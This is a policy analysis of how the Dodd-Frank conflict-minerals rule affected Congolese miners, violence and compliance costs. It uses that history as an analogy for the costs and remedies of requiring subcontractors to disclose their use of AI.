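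Exit was also hard to undo. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports* (Nagamori and Nishimura, 2025) shows that after the SEC adopted its rule in 2012, almost all recorded tin exports went to certified smelters in Malaysia and Thailand, and direct sales to China nearly vanished. The SEC's staff relaxed enforcement in April 2017, but the pattern continued until mid-2019, when US restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei set off a rush among Chinese manufacturers to stockpile tin.

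Nagamori and Nishimura also estimated how strongly demand for Congolese tin responded to its price. Before the rule, a 1 percent price rise would have cut demand by about 27 percent, which is plausible for a metal that buyers can get elsewhere. Under the rule, the response was statistically indistinguishable from zero, because certification determined where the tin went. After 2019 it rose to about 10 percent. They inferred these figures from exchange rates because few price records exist before 2017, so the customs data on destinations are firmer evidence.

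### What happened near the mines

Between 710,000 and 860,000 people worked as artisanal miners in the five eastern provinces in 2007. According to a 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem that GAO cites, the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that surveyors visited fell by 42 to 51 percent because of the law.

The most troubling result is in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016), which estimates that the law raised deaths before the first birthday from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births in villages within 20 km of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine in the boycotted area. The paper used a household survey in which mothers listed their children's births and deaths, and it covered children born between 2007 and 2012. It compared the change in infant deaths in these villages with the change in villages farther from such mines and the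 change near similar mines outside the area.

Mothers near the boycotted mines also seem to have used fewer health goods, such as bed nets against malaria, which suggests that lost income was part of the cause of the rise in deaths. Deaths did not rise near gold mines, which the boycott hardly touched, but they did rise near mines that no armed group had controlled. Those communities had been producing the conflict-free metal the law was meant to encourage, and they suffered because buyers did not distinguish between mines.

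An increase of this size needs confirmation from other data, especially because the survey blurs each village's location by up to 10 km to protect privacy. Even a much smaller increase would be serious. Parker and colleagues calculated that to offset the extra deaths, the law would have had to prevent 116 violent events around a child's village in its first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 children in the sample lived near that much violence.

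The law did not reduce violence in those years either. Parker and Vadheim (2017) compared territories inside and outside the boycotted area from 2004 to 2012, using a map of 659 mines. Looting of civilians became at least 143 percent more likely, and battles between militias shifted towards gold areas. In their explanation, many militias lived by taxing miners (at one site, 12 soldiers charged everyone who entered), so they had a reason to keep the miners working and rival groups away. When the tin lost its value, some turned to robbing civilians and others fought for control of gold, which is easy to smuggle and mostly goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia.

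Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines and three more years of data. They recorded whether each of 70 territories had any looting, battles or attacks on civilians in each of 144 months. Their model allows for lasting differences between territories, for events that affected the whole region in a given month, and for mineral prices and rainfall. They found that every ten gold mines in a boycotted territory raised the monthly chance of a battle by 1.2 percentage points. The average boycotted territory had 46.8 gold mines, which gives

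4.68 × 1.2 = 5.6 percentage points.

The monthly chance was 12.7 percent before the law, so this is an increase of 44 percent. The equivalent increases are 51 percent for looting and 28 percent for violence against civilians. Territories without gold mines had no significant increase in any of the three.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* by Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) is much more favourable to the law. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 km across, and counted conflicts from 2010 to 2019. After companies began filing reports in 2014, conflicts in the mining areas of the ten covered countries fell by about 35 percent relative to other areas. In eastern Congo, conflicts decreased where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, and there was weak evidence that they increased where gold mines were common.

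Later the same year, GAO reported that violence in eastern Congo had not decreased. Using data through 2022, it found that violence had spread around gold mines, and that a violent event had become 43 to 95 percent more likely in a given month in the average affected territory with gold. GAO found no effect in neighbouring countries. The SEC objected to parts of the method, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its findings.

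| Study | Years of data | Start of the law's effect | Main result for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | July 2010 | More looting, and more battles near gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | July 2010 | More violence, mainly near gold |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 2015 | Less violence in mining areas, though perhaps more near gold |
| GAO | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | No decrease, and a spread around gold |

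Much of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Baik and colleagues measure change from 2010 to 2014, when the other studies found that the boycott had made violence worse. Suppose a territory had 10 violent events a year before the boycott, 16 a year during it and 12 a year afterwards. A study that starts in 2004 would correctly report an increase, and one that starts in 2010 would correctly report a fall of 25 percent.

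The 35 percent figure comes from large industrial mines across Africa, while the other studies cover artisanal mines in eastern Congo. Industrial mines usually have guards and army support, so some of the improvement near them may have nothing to do with the law. GAO's longer period has the opposite problem, because it includes the return of the rebel group M23 in November 2021, which the law did not cause. None of the studies of eastern Congo can fully separate the effects of the American law from those of Kabila's ban, which covered most of the same territories.

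The studies agree on more than their headlines suggest. The first years of the boycott did harm, and gold areas became more violent or at least no safer. Tin, tantalum and tungsten areas probably improved once certified mines could sell their ore again. Even so, a survey of 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 found armed groups, soldiers or armed criminals interfering at 35 percent of tin, tantalum and tungsten sites, compared with 55 percent of gold sites. The favourable results come from the period when companies were buying from certified smelters, so they support checking suppliers but do little to justify leaving.

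### Apple's instruction of June 2024

In June 2024 Apple told its suppliers to stop sourcing the four metals for its products from the DRC and Rwanda, directly or indirectly, citing the growing conflict, smuggling and illegal taxation. Apple had stronger grounds than the companies that left in 2011, because M23 had just captured the Rubaya mines. If smugglers can put certified tags on their ore, a buyer cannot tell good mines from bad at any reasonable price.

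Yet leaving did not give Apple certainty either. Its filing for 2025 states that the metals in its products may have come from the DRC or adjoining countries, and that it "cannot always determine" their origin, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple says latest conflict minerals review found no basis to link suppliers*. Suppliers may still have followed Apple's instruction, which did not apply to eight of the covered countries. The metals are hard to trace because smelters report the origin of everything they process, not of the metal in a particular part, as AppleInsider's *Apple's latest conflict mineral report contradicts previous complaints over their use* explains. A company that tells its suppliers to leave a country still needs the same tracing to find out whether they did.

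Leaving did not end the accusations against Apple either. The company found no reasonable basis for concluding that its smelters had financed armed groups, but in November 2025 the campaign group International Rights Advocates sued it, alleging that three Chinese smelters had processed coltan smuggled through Rwanda. That December, French prosecutors dropped a complaint by the Congolese government for lack of evidence, while a Belgian one was still under investigation in May 2026 (MacTech, 2026, *Apple says there's no reasonable evidence that links suppliers to armed groups*). The smuggling also continued, and Global Witness set out to trace more than 2,000 tonnes of coltan from Rubaya. Nobody appears to have measured how Apple's decision affected miners' incomes.

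The episode has strengthened the case for abolishing the rule. In their June 2026 letter, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee repeated a Rwandan official's complaint that the market had become "Africa-free" instead of conflict-free. That description is fair for 2011 but less so for the years that followed, when certified tin from the region found buyers again.

### Why leaving can cost less than checking

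Leaving a supplier can be in a buyer's own interest even when the buyer has no particular reason to suspect that supplier. Suppose a publisher saves $300 by giving a job to a freelancer instead of an agency that accepts liability for errors. There is a 5 percent chance that undisclosed AI use will embarrass the publisher, at a cost of $20,000, and a check that would reveal the problem in time costs $500. The saving is smaller than either the cost of the check or the expected loss of $1,000 without it.

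Using the freelancer without a check saves the publisher $300 but carries a 5 percent chance of a $20,000 loss, or $1,000 on average. If the publisher checks first, it spends $500 and keeps the $300 saving 95 percent of the time, which is worth $285 on average. It loses money either way, so it goes to the agency. Now suppose a large contractor with the same risk and the same cost of checking would save it $5,000. The publisher gains $4,000 on average without a check and 0.95 × $5,000 − $500 = $4,250 with one, so it checks the contractor and keeps it.

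In general, if v is the saving from using the supplier, p the chance of a costly exposure, H its cost and k the cost of a check, the buyer leaves when

v < pH and (1 − p)v < k.

The freelancer and the contractor are equally trustworthy, but only the freelancer loses the work. Of every 20 freelancers the publisher avoids this way, 19 would have caused no trouble. Small suppliers lose the most because a check costs about the same for a small job as for a large one. Congo's miners were in the same position as the freelancer because buyers could easily get tin elsewhere and tracing one small mine was expensive.

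The formula also suggests that buyers could keep small suppliers by sharing a single check, which reduces k for each buyer, as smelter audits do. Baik and colleagues found that more companies bought from a smelter, directly or indirectly, once it was certified. A freelance marketplace or professional association could certify writers in a similar way, although no certificate can guarantee what a writer will do on the next job.

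### Signs of the same pattern with AI

The clearest AI case is the US government's exclusion of Claude, which covered a contractor's defence work but not its work for private customers. Lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Their advice makes commercial sense because employees may use the same accounts for every customer, and code written with Claude for a private customer can later end up in a defence product. Switching to a comparable model from another company may cost less than keeping the two kinds of work apart.

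Legal uncertainty adds to the pressure. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026, but the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law on 25 September. The industry association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the second ruling lets the government treat a vendor's openly stated contract restrictions as a supply-chain risk. A contractor that takes the warning seriously may want to avoid any vendor in a dispute with the government. But legal advice does not show what contractors did, and there appears to be no published count of those that removed Claude from all their work.

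Blanket bans on AI, like King Features' rule for freelancers, are a form of exit from a technology. Like the boycott, they are attractive because the buyer does not have to judge which uses are harmless. They may also have a similar side effect, since minerals went through secretive jurisdictions and banned AI use can move to a private account or a model on the worker's own laptop, where the client has no record of it. The survey finding that employees under a ban were more likely to put company information into public tools is consistent with this, but no one seems to have followed the same suppliers before and after a client imposed a ban.

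There is even less evidence that clients drop small suppliers for using AI. Marco Buscaglia lost his work after the summer supplement, while Deloitte repaid one instalment. These cases fit the idea that small suppliers lose most, but Buscaglia's invented books were also more conspicuous than Deloitte's bad citations. Data on more cases would also be hard to interpret, because some clients stop hiring freelancers when they start using AI for the work themselves. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know whether freelancers who disclosed AI use lost more work than similar freelancers who did not.

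### Remedies that protect suppliers who disclose

A contract can make disclosure safer by including a cure period, in which the supplier may fix a problem before the client can end the contract. The standard default clause in US federal contracts gives a contractor at least ten days' notice for some failures. The supplier might use the time to replace bad references or add a missing note disclosing AI use. A cure period suits honest mistakes and protects small firms from losing a contract over missing paperwork. It cannot help when someone has pasted confidential documents into a public chatbot, because nobody can take them back.

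The other is an amnesty, which lets a supplier that reports its AI use promptly keep its fee and its contract. A supplier gains by hiding its AI use when that costs less on average than disclosing it. Suppose a freelancer who hides her AI use has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, which would cost her $1,000. Hiding then costs her $100 on average. If disclosing would lose her a $200 fee and $50 worth of goodwill, she will hide. Under an amnesty she keeps the fee, so disclosing costs her only $50 and she does better to report.

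An amnesty needs a deadline, or suppliers will wait to see whether anyone notices. A sensible amnesty would end at delivery, with a short extension for a firm that learns later what its subcontractor did. It would not cover a supplier that confesses only after the client has asked about a suspicious reference. It should not cover careless work either. A supplier that qualifies would still have to correct errors at its own expense, but it would not pay an extra penalty for having used AI.

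No one appears to have tested either remedy on AI disclosure by subcontractors, and the nearest evidence is mixed. When ICLR threatened to reject papers for hiding AI use, but not for using it, the disclosure rate was high. On Mechanical Turk, however, about half of the workers suspected of using AI denied it, despite a promise that their answers would not affect their pay. Some may not have believed the promise, and others may have feared losing later work. A promise from an unfamiliar client may therefore achieve little, and contracts don't cover the loss of trust that follows disclosure.

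American pilots can confidentially report an unintentional breach of the rules to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty if they report within ten days. A chain of subcontractors could similarly let a tier-3 freelancer disclose her AI use to an independent recipient, who would tell the client which pages to check without naming her to the firms in between. This would be easiest in a large chain, because in a small one the pages would reveal who wrote them.

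To help at tier 3, an amnesty also has to pass down the chain. The client's promise binds only the client, so the firm that hired the freelancer can still refuse to pay her. The flow-down clause that requires disclosure should also extend the protection, forbidding each firm to withhold payment because a subcontractor reported a permitted use on time. It is harder to prevent a firm from refusing to hire her again. The client could ask the prime contractor to list any subcontractors it dropped after they disclosed AI use, with the reason, so that the client could at least see whether people were losing work for answering honestly.

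## What tracing costs and who pays

An inquiry takes time from every firm in the chain, including those with nothing to report. Before the minerals rule took effect, estimates of its cost ranged from $388 million to $16 billion. Most of the difference came from assumptions about how many suppliers there were and how much new software companies would buy.

### The estimates the SEC weighed

When the SEC proposed its rule in December 2010, it expected companies to spend about 154,000 hours of staff time and $71 million on outside help each year. In the final rule, it estimated that compliance would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million in each later year. It based these estimates mainly on two letters it received after the proposal.

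One estimate came from the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), which later sued to overturn the rule. NAM consulted its members and drew on research from Arizona State University. It assumed that 5,994 companies would have to report and that each had 2,000 direct suppliers. For each supplier, a company would spend two hours changing contract terms and half an hour checking the supplier's answer, at $50 an hour. Each company would also spend $1 million on computer systems, and three in four would pay $100,000 for an audit.

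Tulane University produced the other estimate at the request of staff for Senator Richard Durbin, a co-sponsor of the provision. Tulane assumed about half as many suppliers for a large company and far fewer for a small one, and cut a small company's computer costs to $205,000. But it also counted the time suppliers would spend organizing their own records, which it estimated at 40 hours for a small supplier and 100 for a large one.

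| Cost in billions of dollars | NAM | Tulane | NAM, revised by the SEC | Tulane, revised by the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies: computer systems | 5.99 | 2.56 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| Reporting companies: audits | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Reporting companies: contracts, checks and procedures | 1.50 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Suppliers | 1.39 | 5.14 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| Total | 9.33 | 7.94 | 4.13 | 3.01 |

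The two original totals look similar, but NAM assigned 85 percent of the cost to the reporting companies, while Tulane assigned 65 percent to their suppliers. A reader who saw only the totals might have thought that two independent teams had confirmed each other's estimates.

The SEC's revisions were mostly compromises. It settled on about $250,000 for an average company's computer systems, after rejecting a figure of $1 million. It also rejected the $35,000 suggested by Claigan, an environmental consultancy, because Claigan gave no factual basis for it. The SEC replaced Tulane's estimate of 860,000 suppliers with 278,000, a number from NAM's letter, partly because the Census Bureau counted only 266,175 manufacturing businesses in the United States. That count leaves out foreign suppliers, so the SEC's number may be too low.

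People who expected companies to do less gave lower estimates. Claigan estimated a total of $388 million. It argued that few contracts would need rewriting because standard ones already require suppliers to obey the law, and that the most expensive software for the purpose cost $40,000 in its first year. A research firm sponsored by Global Witness, which campaigned for the rule, interviewed executives at more than 20 companies. It expected the very largest companies to spend $500,000 to $2 million once, and many smaller ones to spend less than a full-time employee's pay in the first year.

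NAM's highest figure, $16 billion, came from a different method. It multiplied 5,994 by the $2.64 million that an average electronics company had reportedly spent complying with an EU directive on hazardous substances. The SEC did not use this figure because NAM had not explained how the two sets of requirements compared.

### What companies have spent since

The total cost was almost certainly lower than the SEC expected, because only 1,321 companies filed in 2014 instead of nearly 6,000, and hardly any needed an audit after the court ruling. Without audits, the SEC's revised figures come to between $267,000 and $383,000 in start-up costs per reporting company. For 1,321 companies, that is roughly $350 million to $505 million, not counting suppliers. The companies that filed may have been larger than those that did not, in which case the true figure would be higher.

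Audits also made up most of the SEC's forecast for later years. They accounted for all of the $207 million at the low end and about three-quarters of the $609 million at the high end.

The SEC's 2024 *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* gives the newest official estimate, 480.6 hours of work per filing for 1,009 companies. Company staff do three-quarters of this, or about 360 hours, and outside professionals do the other 120 at $600 an hour. Outside fees come to about $72,000 per filing and $72.7 million in all. The SEC doesn't put a price on the staff time. At the $50 an hour that NAM and Tulane both used, it would add $18,000 per company, for a total of about $90,000 each and $91 million a year.

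These figures are less reliable than their decimals suggest. In 2012 the SEC estimated 495 hours per company by averaging 933 hours, from one semiconductor company's account of its own work, spread over three years, and 57 hours, from Tulane's assumptions. The current figure of 480.61 probably derives from that average, and the SEC was already using it in February 2016. A company in its tenth year should need less time than a beginner, and the semiconductor company had expected its hours to halve after the first year.

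The SEC's assumed price for outside help has changed much more than its estimate of the hours. It used $200 an hour in 2012, because it expected environmental consultants to do much of the work, and later used $400. At the 2012 rate, the outside bill for 2024 would have been $24 million for the same work. The SEC acknowledges in *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* that its hour estimates are "not derived from a comprehensive or even a representative survey". Nobody commented on them during the 60-day comment period.

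Business groups report much higher costs for some of their members. In a letter urging Congress to repeal the provision, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017) described one company that had spent about $10 million on startup and expected to spend $1 million to $2 million a year afterward. Another wrote to 2,200 suppliers and had up to 100 employees involved at a time. Business Roundtable's *BRT Letter to SEC on Conflict Minerals Disclosures* puts the annual cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars for many members and millions for larger ones.

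Neither group named the companies or explained how it chose them, and both had reason to pick expensive cases. But the figures could be right for a manufacturer with thousands of suppliers, and they are compatible with an average near $90,000 if most filers are much smaller or do much less.

### Costs for firms outside the rule

Suppliers with no duty under the rule still pay for it. The SEC's two revised estimates put suppliers' share of the start-up cost at 34 and 40 percent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that such firms spend "considerable time and expense" on questionnaires, but it gave no figure.

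Small firms pay more relative to their size. Under Tulane's assumptions, a small supplier does 30 hours of work itself and hires a consultant for 10, for a total cost of $3,500. A large supplier's total is $6,500. These costs are 0.35 percent of revenue for a small firm with $1 million in sales and about 0.003 percent for a large firm with $200 million.

A supplier's costs also depend on whether it must repeat the work for each customer. Suppose it has 20 customers and each sends its own form, which takes two hours to complete. The supplier spends 40 hours, or $2,000 at $50 an hour. If all 20 accept the same form, it spends two hours on the answers and perhaps five minutes sending each copy, or about $183 in total. The minerals template made this possible, and the SEC helped by giving every company the same reporting year, so a supplier could prepare its answers once.

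Sharing smelter audits would save even more. A tin industry body told the SEC that each audit would cost about $60,000. A company that audited all 278 smelters GAO identified would spend $16.7 million. If the 1,009 filers shared the cost of one audit per smelter, each filer would pay about $16,500.

Some of the expense falls on traders and governments far removed from the companies that file. The same industry body expected a trader that kept buying from the DRC region to spend about $100,000 a year on extra administration, and one that stopped buying there to spend perhaps half that. In 2015 a Rwandan minister told Congress that his ministry had spent about $6.1 million of its $19.8 million budget to meet due diligence requirements. He was arguing against the rule, but even a smaller share would be a heavy expense for a poor country's government.

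The 2012 estimates also left out the cost to miners when buyers withdrew from the region. The SEC acknowledged that the expense of compliance gave companies an incentive to choose suppliers that bought only from outside the region, but it did not try to estimate the cost of the consequences.

### What contractors say about AI clauses

There appears to be no comparable estimate for AI disclosure. The industry comments on GSA's June 2026 draft contain many complaints about cost but no dollar figures. The comments come from associations whose members would have had to comply.

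The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected most concretely to the draft's requirement for audit logs, which it read as forcing every employee to record every use of an AI tool, and which it called "operationally unworkable". If an employee uses AI 20 times a day and takes a minute to record each use, logging costs about $3,700 a year per employee at $50 an hour and 220 working days, so the complaint is reasonable. But the Coalition was willing to keep the duty to name the models used, which suggests that even contractors who opposed much of the clause would accept a single disclosure per contract.

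The Coalition also objected to terms that would have shifted other costs to contractors. One would have barred extra charges that materially impaired the government's ability to move its data to another service. Another would have made contractors pay to shut down a system that failed the clause's standards for unbiased AI, up to a limit set by each contracting officer. These costs have little to do with finding out who used AI, and a buyer that wants only disclosure can leave such terms out. The minerals figures do support PSC's concern about small businesses wherever the work per firm is fixed.

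### The price of asking 105 firms

The table below lists unit costs for pricing the running example. It uses figures from the 2012 letters where they are usable, and the rest are invented.

| Task | Time | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the inquiry and writing the report | 40 hours, a quarter of them by a consultant | $3,500 | Tulane's figure for a small company |
| Adding the clause to one contract and sending the form | 2 hours | $100 | NAM's figure for changing contract terms |
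| Answering the form | 1 hour | $50 | Invented |
| Reading one answer | Half an hour | $25 | NAM's figure for checking |
| Chasing one firm that never replies | 1 hour | $50 | Invented |
| An outside check of one "no AI" answer | 4 hours at $200 | $800 | Tulane's rate, invented hours |

As before, each firm cooperates with probability 0.8, 42 of the 105 firms use AI, and half of the AI users that answer deny it. An outside reviewer checks about one in five of the "no" answers by reading the work, looking up its references and talking to whoever did it. A quarter of the "no" answers are false, and we assume reviewers catch half of the false ones they check.

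The client could ask only the 5 firms at tier 1. It could send the questions down the whole chain, reaching the same 73 firms as before. Or it could require every firm to file its answer directly with a register shared by many clients. The register would keep each firm's standing details and supply a standard contract clause, so answering and the contract work would take half an hour each. Its assumed running cost is $500,000 a year, divided among 500 jobs.

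| | Tier 1 only | All tiers | Shared register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms asked | 5 | 73 | 105 |
| Answers | 4 | 58 | 84 |
| Setting up and reporting | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Contracts and forms | $500 | $7,300 | $2,625 |
| Answering | $200 | $2,900 | $2,100 |
| Reading and chasing | $150 | $2,200 | $3,150 |
| Share of the register's costs | – | – | $1,000 |
| Outside checks (1, 9 and 13 firms) | $800 | $7,200 | $10,400 |
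| Total | $5,150 | $23,100 | $22,775 |
| AI users who admit it | 0.8 | 11.6 | 16.8 |
| AI users found by checks | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Share of the 42 AI users found | 2% | 30% | 44% |
| Cost per AI user found | About $5,600 | About $1,800 | About $1,200 |

Asking only tier 1 costs the least in total but the most per AI user found, because the whole setup cost goes toward finding, on average, fewer than one of the 42 firms that used AI. A client that reused the same form and procedure on ten jobs would lower the cost per user found to about $2,200, but it would still miss 98 percent of the firms that used AI.

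Tracing the whole chain finds far more users, but the cost of finding each one depends on how well the lower tiers cooperate. That cost rises from $1,800 to about $2,300 under the less optimistic assumption that firms at the three tiers cooperate with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Even if all 105 firms answered, the inquiry would cost about $35,500 and find only 55 percent of the users, because half would still deny using AI.

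The register does best because answers don't have to pass through firms that might lose them. This advantage depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that firms would reply to a register as readily as to a customer, though the register would need answers from only 55 percent of firms to match the 58 that the chain delivers, and it would then cost about $19,600. The second is that 500 jobs a year would share the register. With fewer than about 43, it would cost more per user found than asking down the chain.

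Outside checks look like poor value at $6,400 for each hidden user found, but they may be worth more as a deterrent. If the prospect of a check cut denials from half to a quarter, an inquiry through all tiers would find 18 users instead of about 13, at a cost of about $1,240 per user. No one has shown that checks on subcontractors have this effect, so a client should try a few before paying for many.

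Higher wages would raise all of these figures but would not change the order of the designs very much. A more serious limitation is that not every use found is a problem. If only one use in ten involved unchecked output or confidential data, the cost per problem found would be about $18,000 for the whole chain and $12,000 with the register. A client commissioning a $500,000 study might still accept a bill of $23,100, which is less than 5 percent of the price, but a client buying a summer supplement would not, and would do better to pay someone to check the book titles.

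In the all-tiers design, the client pays $10,700 for setup and checks. The prime contractor spends about $650, and the firms below it spend $11,750, or half of the total. A tier-2 firm with four subcontractors spends about $570 on contracts, forms and reminders. A tier-3 freelancer spends $50, or 17 percent of a $300 fee, whereas a 15-minute note would cost about 4 percent.

The client could cover part of this cost by paying each firm $50 for a complete answer. For 58 answers, that would come to $2,900, less than half the cost of the nine checks. The payments would not reduce the total cost, but they would give the firms furthest from the client a reason to reply. If they raised cooperation at every link from 0.8 to 0.9, about 79 firms would answer, and four more firms would admit to using AI than at 0.8.
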